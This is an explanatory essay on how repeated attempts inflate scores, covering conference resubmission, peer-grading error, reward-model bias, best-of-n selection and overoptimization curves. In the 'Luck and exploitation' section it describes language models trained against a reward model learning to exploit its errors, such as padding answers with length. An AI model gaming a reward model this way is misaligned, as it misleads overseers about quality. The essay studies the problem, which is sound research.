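Academic conferences let authors resubmit rejected papers. A paper is accepted as soon as one round of reviews scores above the acceptance threshold, so the outcome depends on its luckiest round, even though conferences do not record its highest score. In *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) worked out how this affects the quality of the accepted papers.

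In their model, a prestigious conference first announces its acceptance rule. An author then submits a paper there or takes a "sure bet", a venue that accepts everything. The sure bet is worth 1 to the author, and acceptance at the conference is worth V > 1. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a later acceptance by a patience factor η between 0 and 1. Authors know the exact quality of their papers, which does not change between rounds, but reviewers see that quality with fresh noise every time.

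Let P be the chance that a particular paper gets in at a single attempt. An author who resubmits until the conference accepts the paper has an expected value of

U = V P / (1 − η (1 − P))

and should do so if U is greater than 1. Rearranging gives the condition

P > (1 − η) / (V − η)

Zhang and colleagues use V = 5 and η = 0.7 in several of their examples, which makes the right-hand side 0.07. Any paper with more than a 7% chance of acceptance per attempt is therefore worth submitting. Authors in this model learn nothing new about their papers from a rejection, so they keep submitting until they succeed.

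The long-run bar is thus the quality at which a paper has a 7% chance of acceptance each time it is submitted. Suppose that one reviewer scores each paper with a noise standard deviation of 1 point and that the conference accepts scores above 7. A paper with a true quality of 5.5 needs an error of more than 1.5 points to get in, which happens about 7% of the time. With enough resubmissions, all papers better than 5.5 will eventually be accepted, even though the official standard is 7.

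Zhang and colleagues call the difference, 1.5 points here, the resubmission gap. With a single reviewer and the same noise for all papers, the gap does not depend on the official bar. It grows with the noise, the conference's prestige and the authors' patience. With a gap of this size, a conference that wants a real standard of 7 would have to announce 8.5.

The conference may reject most of the submissions it receives in any one year, even though every paper that authors submit eventually gets in. If it accepted all of these papers on first submission to save everyone time, the lower official bar would also lower the real one, and weaker papers would start going through the same cycle of rejection and resubmission.

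A limit on the number of attempts seems an obvious remedy, but in the model it leaves the real bar exactly where it was. Take the strictest limit, a single attempt. An author who submits once and then falls back on the sure bet can expect P V + (1 − P) η. This is greater than 1 under exactly the same condition as before, P > (1 − η) / (V − η). If one attempt is worth making, so is the next, because the odds and the rewards have not changed. If it isn't, no number of permitted attempts will make it worthwhile. For a limit of T attempts, the expected value is

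1 + (U − 1) × (1 − (η (1 − P))^T)

The last factor is always positive, so the limit changes how much authors stand to gain but not which papers are worth submitting.

The limit does change how many of those papers get in. With three attempts, a paper of quality 5.5 in the example has about a 20% chance of ever being accepted, whereas without a limit it would eventually get in. A paper of quality 7, exactly the official standard, has an 87.5% chance, so one in eight such papers never gets in. The limit saves reviewers' time but keeps out some good papers, and authors of weak papers still have as much reason to try.

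Delay affects the real bar more directly. If η rises from 0.7 to 0.9, because decisions come faster or authors care less about waiting, the gap in the example widens from 1.5 to almost 2 points. Zhang and colleagues point out that slow reviews and tedious formatting rules could discourage weak submissions for the same reason, but do not recommend either, since their analysis largely leaves out the burden on authors.

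Students in an online course can resubmit work after little more than a wait, and those who fail have little reason to settle for the mark they have. If such a course had a passing mark of 33 and noise of 8 points, a project that deserved 27 would have a 23% chance of passing on each attempt and a better than even chance of passing within three.

Real authors are less sure of the quality of their work than the authors in the model, and a few bad reviews may persuade them to give up. Zhang and colleagues also simulated such authors, and let the conference combine a paper's new reviews with those from all earlier rounds. This reduced the number of reviews needed but only slightly raised the best quality the conference could achieve.

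## Error that is redrawn and error that stays with the work

Resubmitting an unchanged project can raise its grade only because the grading error changes from one grading to the next. Predicting how repeated attempts affect a score therefore requires knowing which parts of the error change between attempts.

### The parts of a grading error

Split the error E in S = Q + E as follows:

S = Q + L + F + ε

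L is the grader's leniency, the amount by which the grader marks everything too high or too low. F is the grader's fixed reaction to this particular work, such as two extra points for a neat layout. ε is fresh noise, which takes a new value each time, even when the same grader marks the same work again. L and F together are the fixed error, because the grader repeats both whenever they mark the same work.

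Suppose a project deserves 35 points and a peer gives it 27. This peer marks everyone 2 points too low, took off 3 points for variable names that most people would accept, and overlooked a paragraph worth 3 points. On another day, the same peer might notice the paragraph and give 30. A different peer would have different leniency (L), tastes (F) and lapses (ε). Grading by a new peer therefore redraws all three, while a second reading by the same peer redraws only ε.

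This is why the calculations for the online course could treat the whole error as fresh noise. The exception is error that graders share. If most students misread an ambiguous rubric in the same way, new peers will repeat the mistake.

Courses differ in whether graders' leniency or their inconsistency causes more error. In the first run of the design course, Piech and colleagues used a statistical model that corrects for each grader's leniency, which reduced the typical error from about 8 percentage points to 5.4. Also accounting for differences in graders' consistency barely reduced it further. In a computer science course, *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) found that inconsistency caused more error than leniency did. *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades* (2024), an analysis of 108 university students, attributes an average of 16.3% of the variance in grades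 to the graders. Whether the error comes from leniency or inconsistency matters a great deal when the same grader marks every attempt, but hardly at all when the student gets new peers each time.

### Measuring the parts

Educational researchers estimate these parts with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the theory divides error among sources such as raters, tasks and occasions. Classical test theory combines them in a single error term. The basic method is to have several graders mark the same works more than once and see which differences persist. In this invented example, two judges mark two essays twice.

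| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 69, 73 | 62, 64 |
| Judge B | 60, 62 | 64, 66 |

The two marks in each cell differ by 2 to 4 points even though the judge and the essay are the same, so this difference is fresh noise. Judge A's marks average 67 and Judge B's 63, so A is 4 points more lenient. Judge A also puts the first essay 8 points above the second on average, whereas Judge B puts it 4 points below. This reversal comes from the judges reacting differently to the particular essays, since leniency would shift a judge's marks for both essays equally.

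A real study uses many more essays, calculates a variance (the square of the standard deviation) for each part, and subtracts the disagreement that fresh noise alone would produce. It needs repeated marks because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, a judge's fixed reaction to a work can't be separated from fresh noise with only one mark per cell.

*LLM Judges as Raters* applied the method to 977 Brazilian student essays, which 12 language-model judges marked three times each.

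| Source of the differences in marks | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| Leniency of the judges | 16.7% |
| Judges' fixed reactions to particular essays and topics | 15.3% |
| Fresh noise between runs | 7.8% |

The fixed reactions contributed about twice as much variance as fresh noise, which was the smallest of the four parts. Checking these judges only by running them again would have revealed the fresh noise but missed the other errors.

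*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem with simulated scores for 120 written requests by learners of English. Repeated runs of one model with one set of instructions had an agreement of about 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement. But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 once differences between models and between wordings of the instructions counted as error. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87.

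Kishore had also built a flaw into the simulation. All three models gave longer responses more credit than human raters did, by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for every additional 9.5 words. Because all three shared this bias, the analysis counted the extra credit as a real difference between the responses. Only a comparison with the human marks revealed the bias. The 60.2% in the table above may likewise include errors that all 12 judges make, so it is not necessarily the share that comes from true quality.

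### How disagreement among labellers becomes fixed error

A reward model has fixed error but no fresh noise, although it is trained on the choices of people, who are noisy graders. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators usually agree with each other 60–75% of the time. If a system asked a new person about every answer, much of this disagreement would act as fresh noise. But developers collect the labels once and train a model on them, and the model repeats whatever it learned from that set.

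Suppose that in ten of the training comparisons the two answers are equally good, but one of them is in numbered steps. The labellers choose at random and happen to pick the numbered answer eight times. A split at least this uneven, in one direction or the other, occurs by chance about once in nine times. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of

ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

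A reward model that fitted these ten comparisons exactly would add 1.39 points to every later answer written in numbered steps. A different group of labellers could easily have split the other way, but regrading an answer with the finished model gives the same score.

More data reduces errors of this kind. With a thousand such comparisons, chance would rarely produce a difference above 0.13 points. If a quarter of all labels are wrong at random, a preference that everybody shares appears in the data as 75%. The score difference shrinks to 1.1 points, but the better answer still scores higher. The lasting errors come from chance patterns in limited data and from mistakes that labellers tend to make in the same direction.

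Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that ordinary training rewards a model for agreeing with the recorded label, whether or not the label is right, so a wrong label pulls the model towards the wrong answer. They used software to flag suspicious labels in public datasets, and the share flagged ranged from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The highest figures probably overstate the share of wrong labels, because the software can also flag a defensible choice that is hard to predict.

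Coste and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by flipping 25% of the labels from a large "gold" reward model and training five smaller reward models on the result. They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers by the five models' average score. This led to overoptimization with the flipped labels but not with clean ones. The five models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data, so they had all learned from the same wrong labels, and averaging their scores could not remove the errors those labels caused in all five.

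Fixed error can come from the language model a reward model is built on, as well as from the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with others. More preference data reduced the difference, but in one family of reward models it was still large after more than 630,000 preferences. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour answers written by their own base model.

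### Errors that several graders share

A group of graders removes error only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose k graders have errors of equal size, σ_E, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ_E² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Let ρ be the share of error variance that graders have in common. Averaging four graders cuts the variance to 25% of a single grader's when ρ = 0, but only to 62.5% when ρ = 0.5, where no number of graders can bring it below 50%. The average of k graders is as accurate as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent graders.

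Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten language-model judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. The judges' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

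Question difficulty seems to explain little of the correlation between judges' errors, though hard questions could make independent judges fail together. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among the strong judges stayed almost unchanged on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But they measured difficulty by the mistakes of weaker judges, which may not show what strong judges find hard.

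Reward models share errors too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch, identical except for their random seeds, and made five reward models from each. They used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and the others to score that answer. The others scored it lower than the model that had picked it, and those built on a different language model scored it lowest. Some of the fixed error is therefore specific to one reward model, and some is shared by all those built on the same language model. The comparison cannot detect errors that come from the labels, because all the reward models for a given task learned from the same labels.

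### When the drift carries over

The argument that scores drift upwards with learned graders, as they do with peers, has four premises:

1. Scores contain error.
2. The system keeps the highest score.
3. The error differs between attempts.
4. The error is unrelated to quality.

Under these conditions, the highest-scoring attempt tends to have an error in its favour, and that error is likely to be larger when there are more attempts. The first two premises hold both in a course that records the best grade and in best-of-n selection. Whether the third holds depends on what changes between attempts.

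| Attempts | What changes | What stays the same | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same project, new peers | L, F and ε | Quality and shared error | Yes |
| Same text, same reward model | Nothing | Everything | No |
| Same text, language-model judge that varies between runs | ε | Quality, L and F | Yes, from ε only |
| New texts, same reward model (best-of-n) | Quality and F | L | Yes |
| New texts, language-model judge that varies between runs | Quality, F and ε | L | Yes |

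A reward model that always computes the same score from the same text will repeat its error when someone resubmits that text, so the third premise fails. Best-of-n restores the premise because each candidate is a different text with its own error. How far the premise holds depends on how much the candidates differ, since near-copies of one answer will get nearly the same error.

Leniency doesn't affect which candidate best-of-n selects, because it shifts every candidate's score equally. Bradley–Terry training uses only the differences between scores, so a reward model's scores are fixed only up to an arbitrary constant, and its leniency cannot be measured. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this constant can differ from one question to the next.

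The fourth premise always holds for unchanged work, because its quality is the same at every attempt. For new texts it's an assumption about the grader, and it can fail in either direction. A grader that bunches its marks towards the middle underrates good work, so the best candidate's score may even be too low. Selection may pick poor candidates if the grader rewards something harmful and so overrates bad work.

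Some graders do bunch their marks toward the middle. Piech and colleagues noticed that peers marked weak submissions too high and strong ones too low. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports an apparently large effect on the Brazilian essays, where judges were 62 points above the human mark for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest, out of 1,000. Much of that could be regression to the mean, because the essays with the highest human marks include many that the human graders overrated. A fairer check used English essays marked by two people, sorting them by one person's marks and comparing the judges' marks with the other's. The judges bunched their marks on two of the four sets of essays, showed no clear tendency on another and did the opposite on the last. The fourth premise therefore has to be checked separately for each task.

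### Dividing the gain between quality and error

When all four premises hold, a short calculation divides the rise in the score into real improvement and inflation. Suppose that the candidates' true qualities have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ_Q, and that their errors average zero with a standard deviation of σ_E. Both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. The variances then add, so the standard deviation of the scores is

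σ = √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

and the reliability, the share of the variance that comes from quality, is

h² = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

The highest of n scores is on average σκ above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. Among all candidates with a given score S, the average quality is

μ + h² (S − μ)

If h² is 0.5, a candidate who scores 4 points above the mean is on average 2 points better than the mean and has 2 points of favourable error. The selection depends only on scores, so the winner is on average exactly as good as any other candidate with the same score. Putting the winner's average score into this formula gives

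gain in true quality = h²σκ

inflation = (1 − h²)σκ

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives this division for programs that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best score. The first line is the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much the next generation will improve, where h² is the heritability of a trait. The second line is the optimizer's curse. In nine sets of experiments, the predicted share of real improvement differed from the observed share by an average of 0.064, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula was too optimistic where the true effects of the rewrites included more extreme values than a bell curve would produce.

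For 16 attempts κ is 1.77. The table compares five cases, with the error measured by how much it varies between attempts.

| 16 attempts | SD of quality | SD of error | h² | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Rise in inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts, very different in quality | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 3.95 | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| New texts, quality and error vary equally | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
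| New texts, similar in quality | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| Unchanged work, fresh noise | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| Unchanged work, same score every time | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the grader's score may still be far off, but it is off by the same amount each time, so repeated attempts add no inflation. In the rows with an error of 1, inflation shrinks as the candidates differ more in quality, and *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* proves a general version of this. Best-of-n therefore inflates scores less than resubmitting unchanged work to equally noisy peers, even though it raises scores more.

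The table also shows that reliability depends on the candidates as well as the grader. A grader with an error of 1 has a reliability of 0.80 when the candidates differ greatly in quality and 0.20 when they are similar. A reward model that does well on a test with obviously good and bad answers may be much less reliable when it chooses among 16 answers that one language model wrote to the same question.

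Error that all the candidates share does not affect which one wins. Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, but half of the error variance is common to all 16 answers, perhaps because the grader overrates every answer on a certain subject. The winner then gains 1.44 in quality instead of 1.25, and selection adds only 0.72 of inflation.

When a system grades each candidate only once, these results are the same whether the error is fixed or fresh. The distinction matters when the same grader marks the winner again. Suppose a language-model judge has fixed error with a standard deviation of 0.8 and fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, for a combined standard deviation of 1. The winner of 16 scores 2.50 above the average candidate, but its true advantage is 1.25. A second grading would lower the measured advantage to about 2.05, because it removes the effect of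 the first run's fresh noise but leaves the judge's fixed error in the score.

The measured variances for the Brazilian essays imply that if one of the 12 judges picked the best of 16 essays on the same topic, the winner would score about 244 points above the average essay. Of these, 24 would come from fresh noise and 44 from the judge's own fixed reaction. The other 175 would come from differences on which the judges agree, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.72.

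That figure is almost certainly too high, because the judges may agree by making the same errors. Their marks correlated with human marks at only 0.47 to 0.56. If the human marks were perfect, the reliability would be the square of this correlation, or about 0.27, and only 66 of the 244 points would be real. Human marks also contain errors, so the true share probably lies between this estimate and the higher one.

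When a question has a single right answer, quality takes only two values and the bell curve does not apply, but the extremes are the same. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) shows that if right and wrong answers have the same distribution of rewards, best-of-n is right no more often than a single answer. With a perfect reward model, it is right whenever at least one candidate is correct. On one mathematics question, single answers were right 30% of the time. Best-of-n did better, but the rewards of right and wrong answers overlapped, and its success rate stayed below 80% even for large n.

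### Luck and exploitation

In all of these calculations the attempts are blind, meaning that earlier scores do not affect what the next attempt contains. The student resubmits the same files, or the language model writes all its answers before any are scored. The inflation then comes from luck. Exploitation begins when a writer uses the grader's scores or comments to decide what to change. The writer can be a person, or a program that trains or prompts a language model to score higher.

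Suppose a reward model scores long texts too high, so that each unnecessary paragraph adds 0.5 points of error to the score but lowers the text's quality by 0.2 points. A writer who adds a paragraph sees the score rise by 0.3 and adds another. After ten paragraphs, the score is 3 points higher and the quality 2 points lower. If blind selection with a reliability of 0.5 had produced the same 3-point rise, quality would have improved by 1.5 points on average.

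The fourth premise fails here because the error is no longer independent of the text's quality. The writer adds padding because the grader rewards it, and each padded paragraph increases the error and lowers the quality. The formula for dividing the gain therefore does not apply, and neither does the slow growth of κ, which means that each further blind attempt adds less than the one before. Guided revision can add the same amount at every step for as long as the grader keeps rewarding the change.

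A writer can learn to exploit a grader's error only if the error persists, because fresh noise will be different next time. With new peers at every submission, a student can exploit only what most peers have in common, such as a liking for long description files. With a single reward model, everything a writer learns about its fixed error remains useful. A reward model is therefore safer than a group of peers against someone who resubmits the same work, but more vulnerable to someone who revises the work to suit the grader.

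*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the preference models it tested favoured the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Across all the features studied, which also included jargon and vagueness, the models' choices conflicted with those of most human judges in 39.4% of cases.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models trained to earn high scores from a reward model learned to exploit it. As training went on, different reward models' rankings of the texts diverged, as one would expect if the texts were increasingly fitted to one model's errors. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. Using five reward models together reduced these problems but did not eliminate them, because all five made some of the same mistakes.

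Best-of-n is blind in this sense, but a reward model's errors are less random than those of careless peers. If the model overrates length, the selected answers will tend to be too long on question after question, even though no writer aimed for length. Guided revision can improve the work as well as exploit the grader's errors. If a student fixes a broken script after reading a peer's comment, both the project's quality and its score should rise.

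## Best-of-n selection: the reward model's score against true quality

Measuring how best-of-n affects quality takes two graders, one to pick the winner and another to judge how good it really is. Quality differs little between neighbouring values of n, so researchers need judgments of thousands of winners to see a trend, and paying people for these would be expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model to judge the winners.

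### A gold model and its proxies

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), and they treated its scores as true quality. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. In the main experiments, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the candidates, a proxy picked the winner, and the gold model scored it.

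With this design, the error E is known exactly for every answer, since it is the proxy's score minus the gold score. The main limitation of the work, according to Gao and colleagues, is that the results leave out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want.

One question from the experiment was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy with 12 million parameters made these selections:

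| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as candidates are added, because a new candidate replaces the winner only if it scores higher. The system selected the right answer, a sponge, with ten candidates, but had switched to a wrong one by thirty. The gold scores rise and fall, and the highest goes to the pothole, so the gold model also scores a wrong answer above the right one. Scores on single questions are erratic, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

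### How far selection moves the answers

Gao and colleagues plotted quality against a measure of how much selection changes the answers, rather than against n itself. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible winner, take the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made it, then average over the winners. For best-of-n the result is

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. With 16 candidates, K is about 1.84 nats.

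The formula follows from the answers' ranks. If all the answers the language model could write are ranked from lowest score to highest, each has a position u on a scale from 0 to 1, and a single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the best answer's position has density n uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the best answers gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

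This derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score. If a question has only one possible answer, selection changes nothing, so the true distance is zero for every n. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the formula as an upper limit, which is about 4.5 nats for 256 candidates.

The square root of the distance, d = √K, is a convenient scale for comparing the experiments with the bell-curve calculation, because the expected maximum κ of n standard normal variables is about 1.3d for any n from 2 to 1,000. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the score and the quality should therefore both rise almost linearly with d, with quality rising more slowly.

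### The curve that Gao and colleagues found

The proxy scores did eventually grow roughly in line with d, although Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted them well. The gold scores rose more slowly and then fell. Their average followed

gain in gold score = d (α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The table shows the curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

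| n | Distance K (nats) | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen candidates give about four-fifths of the largest possible gain, which comes at around 1,400 candidates. Beyond that, quality declines very slowly as n grows, and the whole gain would be lost only when d reached 5, which would take about 200 billion candidates. With these values, too large an n mainly wastes computation and produces a misleading score, while the loss of quality is small. With a larger β, quality would peak at a smaller n, and the loss would also become important at a smaller n.

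Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it for n up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

Gao and colleagues also derived the bell-curve result for how much of a score's rise is quality and how much is error, and pointed out that it can't explain their findings. Under that calculation, quality always rises with the score, only more slowly. In their experiments quality fell, which means that some errors either depend on quality or don't follow a bell curve. They think most of the fall comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

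Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a smaller β. For a proxy of fixed size, more training data also raised the gold scores and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing. Repeating the same data made little difference. Guessing gives a prediction error of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and training on them four times gave 0.684, while training once on 8,000 gave 0.655. Larger proxies did not seem to need much less data than smaller ones to beat guessing, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be specific to their setup, because it contradicts some of their other results.

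The size of the language model that wrote the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with. But the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and quality peaked at almost the same distance, so better candidates did not make the proxy's scores more trustworthy.

### How much selection the training data can support

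The 2022 experiments left open how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for it. If a reward model has learned from M comparisons and selection may move the answers by at most K nats, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

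The minimum comes from two limits in the theory, which assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. One limit depends on distance. A system that moves the answers by K nats cannot raise their average quality by more than σ√(2K), however good its grader is. For 16 candidates, this allows a gain of up to 1.92σ, slightly more than the 1.77σ that a perfect grader would achieve.

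The other limit comes from the number of comparisons in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in the theory they provide no information about any others. If a share p of all answers is relevant to the question, the comparisons cover about 2pM relevant ones. A system can't do better than pick the best of these, and the best of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also show that a system can come within a constant factor of both limits.

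In their experiments, the gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions, about a third of them on coding, and the researchers paired these answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They had each proxy choose among n answers to each of 128 new questions, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

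For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The returns to more data therefore diminish quickly. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from roughly the first 10,000. The good fit also suggests that this setup had no threshold at 2,000 comparisons. About three of the ten proxies in the fit had 2,000 or fewer, so the curve would have fit poorly if scores had stayed flat up to that point.

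The evidence for the exact form of the law is weaker. A curve based on log M, without the square root, accounted for 99.0% with the same proxy, which is practically as good. A statistical test favours the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels are exact. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better, at 95.4% against 95.1%.

In that test, the researchers drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability instead of always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. This noise changed 33.6% of the labels, but the peak still grew slowly and steadily with the amount of data. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Coste and colleagues that flipped labels caused overoptimization, because the new law describes the height of the peak and their result concerned quality beyond it.

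The new law differs from the 2022 formula in the same way. In both, quality at first rises with the square root of the distance. The 2022 curve then turns down because it follows a given reward model as n keeps increasing. The new law levels off at a height that depends on the data, because it describes the best result a developer could get by stopping at the right point. It also replaces some guesswork, since the 2022 formula's α and β must be estimated separately for each reward model, and Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how they change with the amount of data.

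In principle, the law implies that developers should increase K in proportion to log M, so that n grows as some power of the number of comparisons. It doesn't give a value for n, because the experiments did not measure p and the constants in the theory are loose. The experiments also can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones, because the researchers enlarged the training set by adding new questions, always with 300 comparisons each. The smallest set covered only two questions. Real reward models were also useful on answers they had never seen, whereas the theory treats any answer outside the comparisons as a blind guess, so the theory may give the right curve for partly the wrong reasons.

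These results concern the peak in quality, so they do not show how far the score overstates quality. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* measured that gap directly, with proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters and the average of two larger reward models as gold. Using 64 candidates per question, the study calculated the share of the rise in proxy score that had no matching rise in gold score. That share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The exact percentages depend on how the scales are matched, and the researchers gave proxy and gold scores the same spread. But the share fell with more training data for all three families of language models that wrote the answers.

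### Answers that pass or fail

Many tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, and the grader may simply pass or fail them. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what best-of-n does in this case.

Suppose a language model answers a certain question correctly 30% of the time. The grader passes 10% of the wrong answers (false positives) and fails 10% of the right ones (false negatives). Of all answers, 27% are then right and pass, and another 7% are wrong and pass. The chance that a single answer passes is 34%, and the chance that at least one of n answers does is

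1 − 0.66ⁿ

If several answers pass, the system returns one of them at random. That answer is right with probability 0.27/0.34, or 79.4%. If none passes, it returns a failed answer, which has a 4.5% chance of being right. The overall accuracy is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each case occurs.

| n | At least one answer passes | Returned answer is right | Gap (percentage points) |
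|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 30.0% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 56.4% | 46.8% | 9.6 |
| 4 | 81.0% | 65.2% | 15.8 |
| 8 | 96.4% | 76.7% | 19.7 |
| 16 | 99.9% | 79.3% | 20.6 |
| Very large | 100% | 79.4% | 20.6 |

At n = 8, the system was still wrong nearly a quarter of the time, though the pass rate alone would suggest it had almost solved the problem. The widening gap between pass rate and accuracy is drift rather than overoptimization, since accuracy never falls. After 16 candidates, further attempts are practically useless because the grader can't rank one passing answer above another.

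When a grader passes some wrong answers, its false negatives lower the ceiling on accuracy, because they remove right answers from the group that passes. If the grader in the example failed half of the right answers instead of a tenth, the ceiling would drop from 79% to 68%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives put a ceiling on accuracy while false negatives only delay the improvement. Their conclusion about false negatives holds if the grader never passes a wrong answer, since accuracy then approaches 100% however many right answers it fails.

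The ceiling also depends heavily on how hard the question is. With the original grader, the ceiling is 99% for a question that the language model gets right 90% of the time, but 32% for one it gets right 5% of the time, because most of the answers that pass are wrong. Best-of-n is therefore less trustworthy on harder questions, which are the ones people would most like help with.

Real graders can be much worse than the one in the example. Agrawal and colleagues list error rates for models that check individual steps in mathematical solutions. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the incorrect ones, while GPT-4o accepted 83% and 42%. These rates are for single steps in a test full of plausible mistakes, so they don't carry over directly to whole answers. If a grader passed whole answers at Qwen-PRM-7B's rates, best-of-n could only raise accuracy from 30% to 37%.

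### What small values of n can predict

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for questions with right and wrong answers, a developer who sees accuracy rise over a few small values of n cannot safely assume that the trend will continue. Their analysis allows any scores, not just pass and fail. It uses the grader's ROC curve, which plots, for every possible passing score, the share of right answers that would pass against the share of wrong answers that would.

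With two candidates, only one property of this curve matters. It is the area under it, which equals the chance A that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. If a single answer is right with probability π, then

accuracy of best-of-2 = π² + 2π(1 − π)A

Both answers are right with probability π², and the grader has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one with probability 2π(1 − π). The pass/fail grader in the example has A = 0.9, and the formula gives 46.8%, as in the table.

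With a very large n, what matters is the slope of the curve at its start. This slope, s, is how many times likelier a right answer is than a wrong one to get a score at the very top of the grader's range. Accuracy then approaches

sπ / (sπ + 1 − π)

In the example, right answers pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 10%, so s is 9 and the formula gives the same 79.4%. A grader can be very good on average and still have a low s if a few wrong answers get extremely high scores. This is hard to detect from results at low n, because few of the winners have scores that high.

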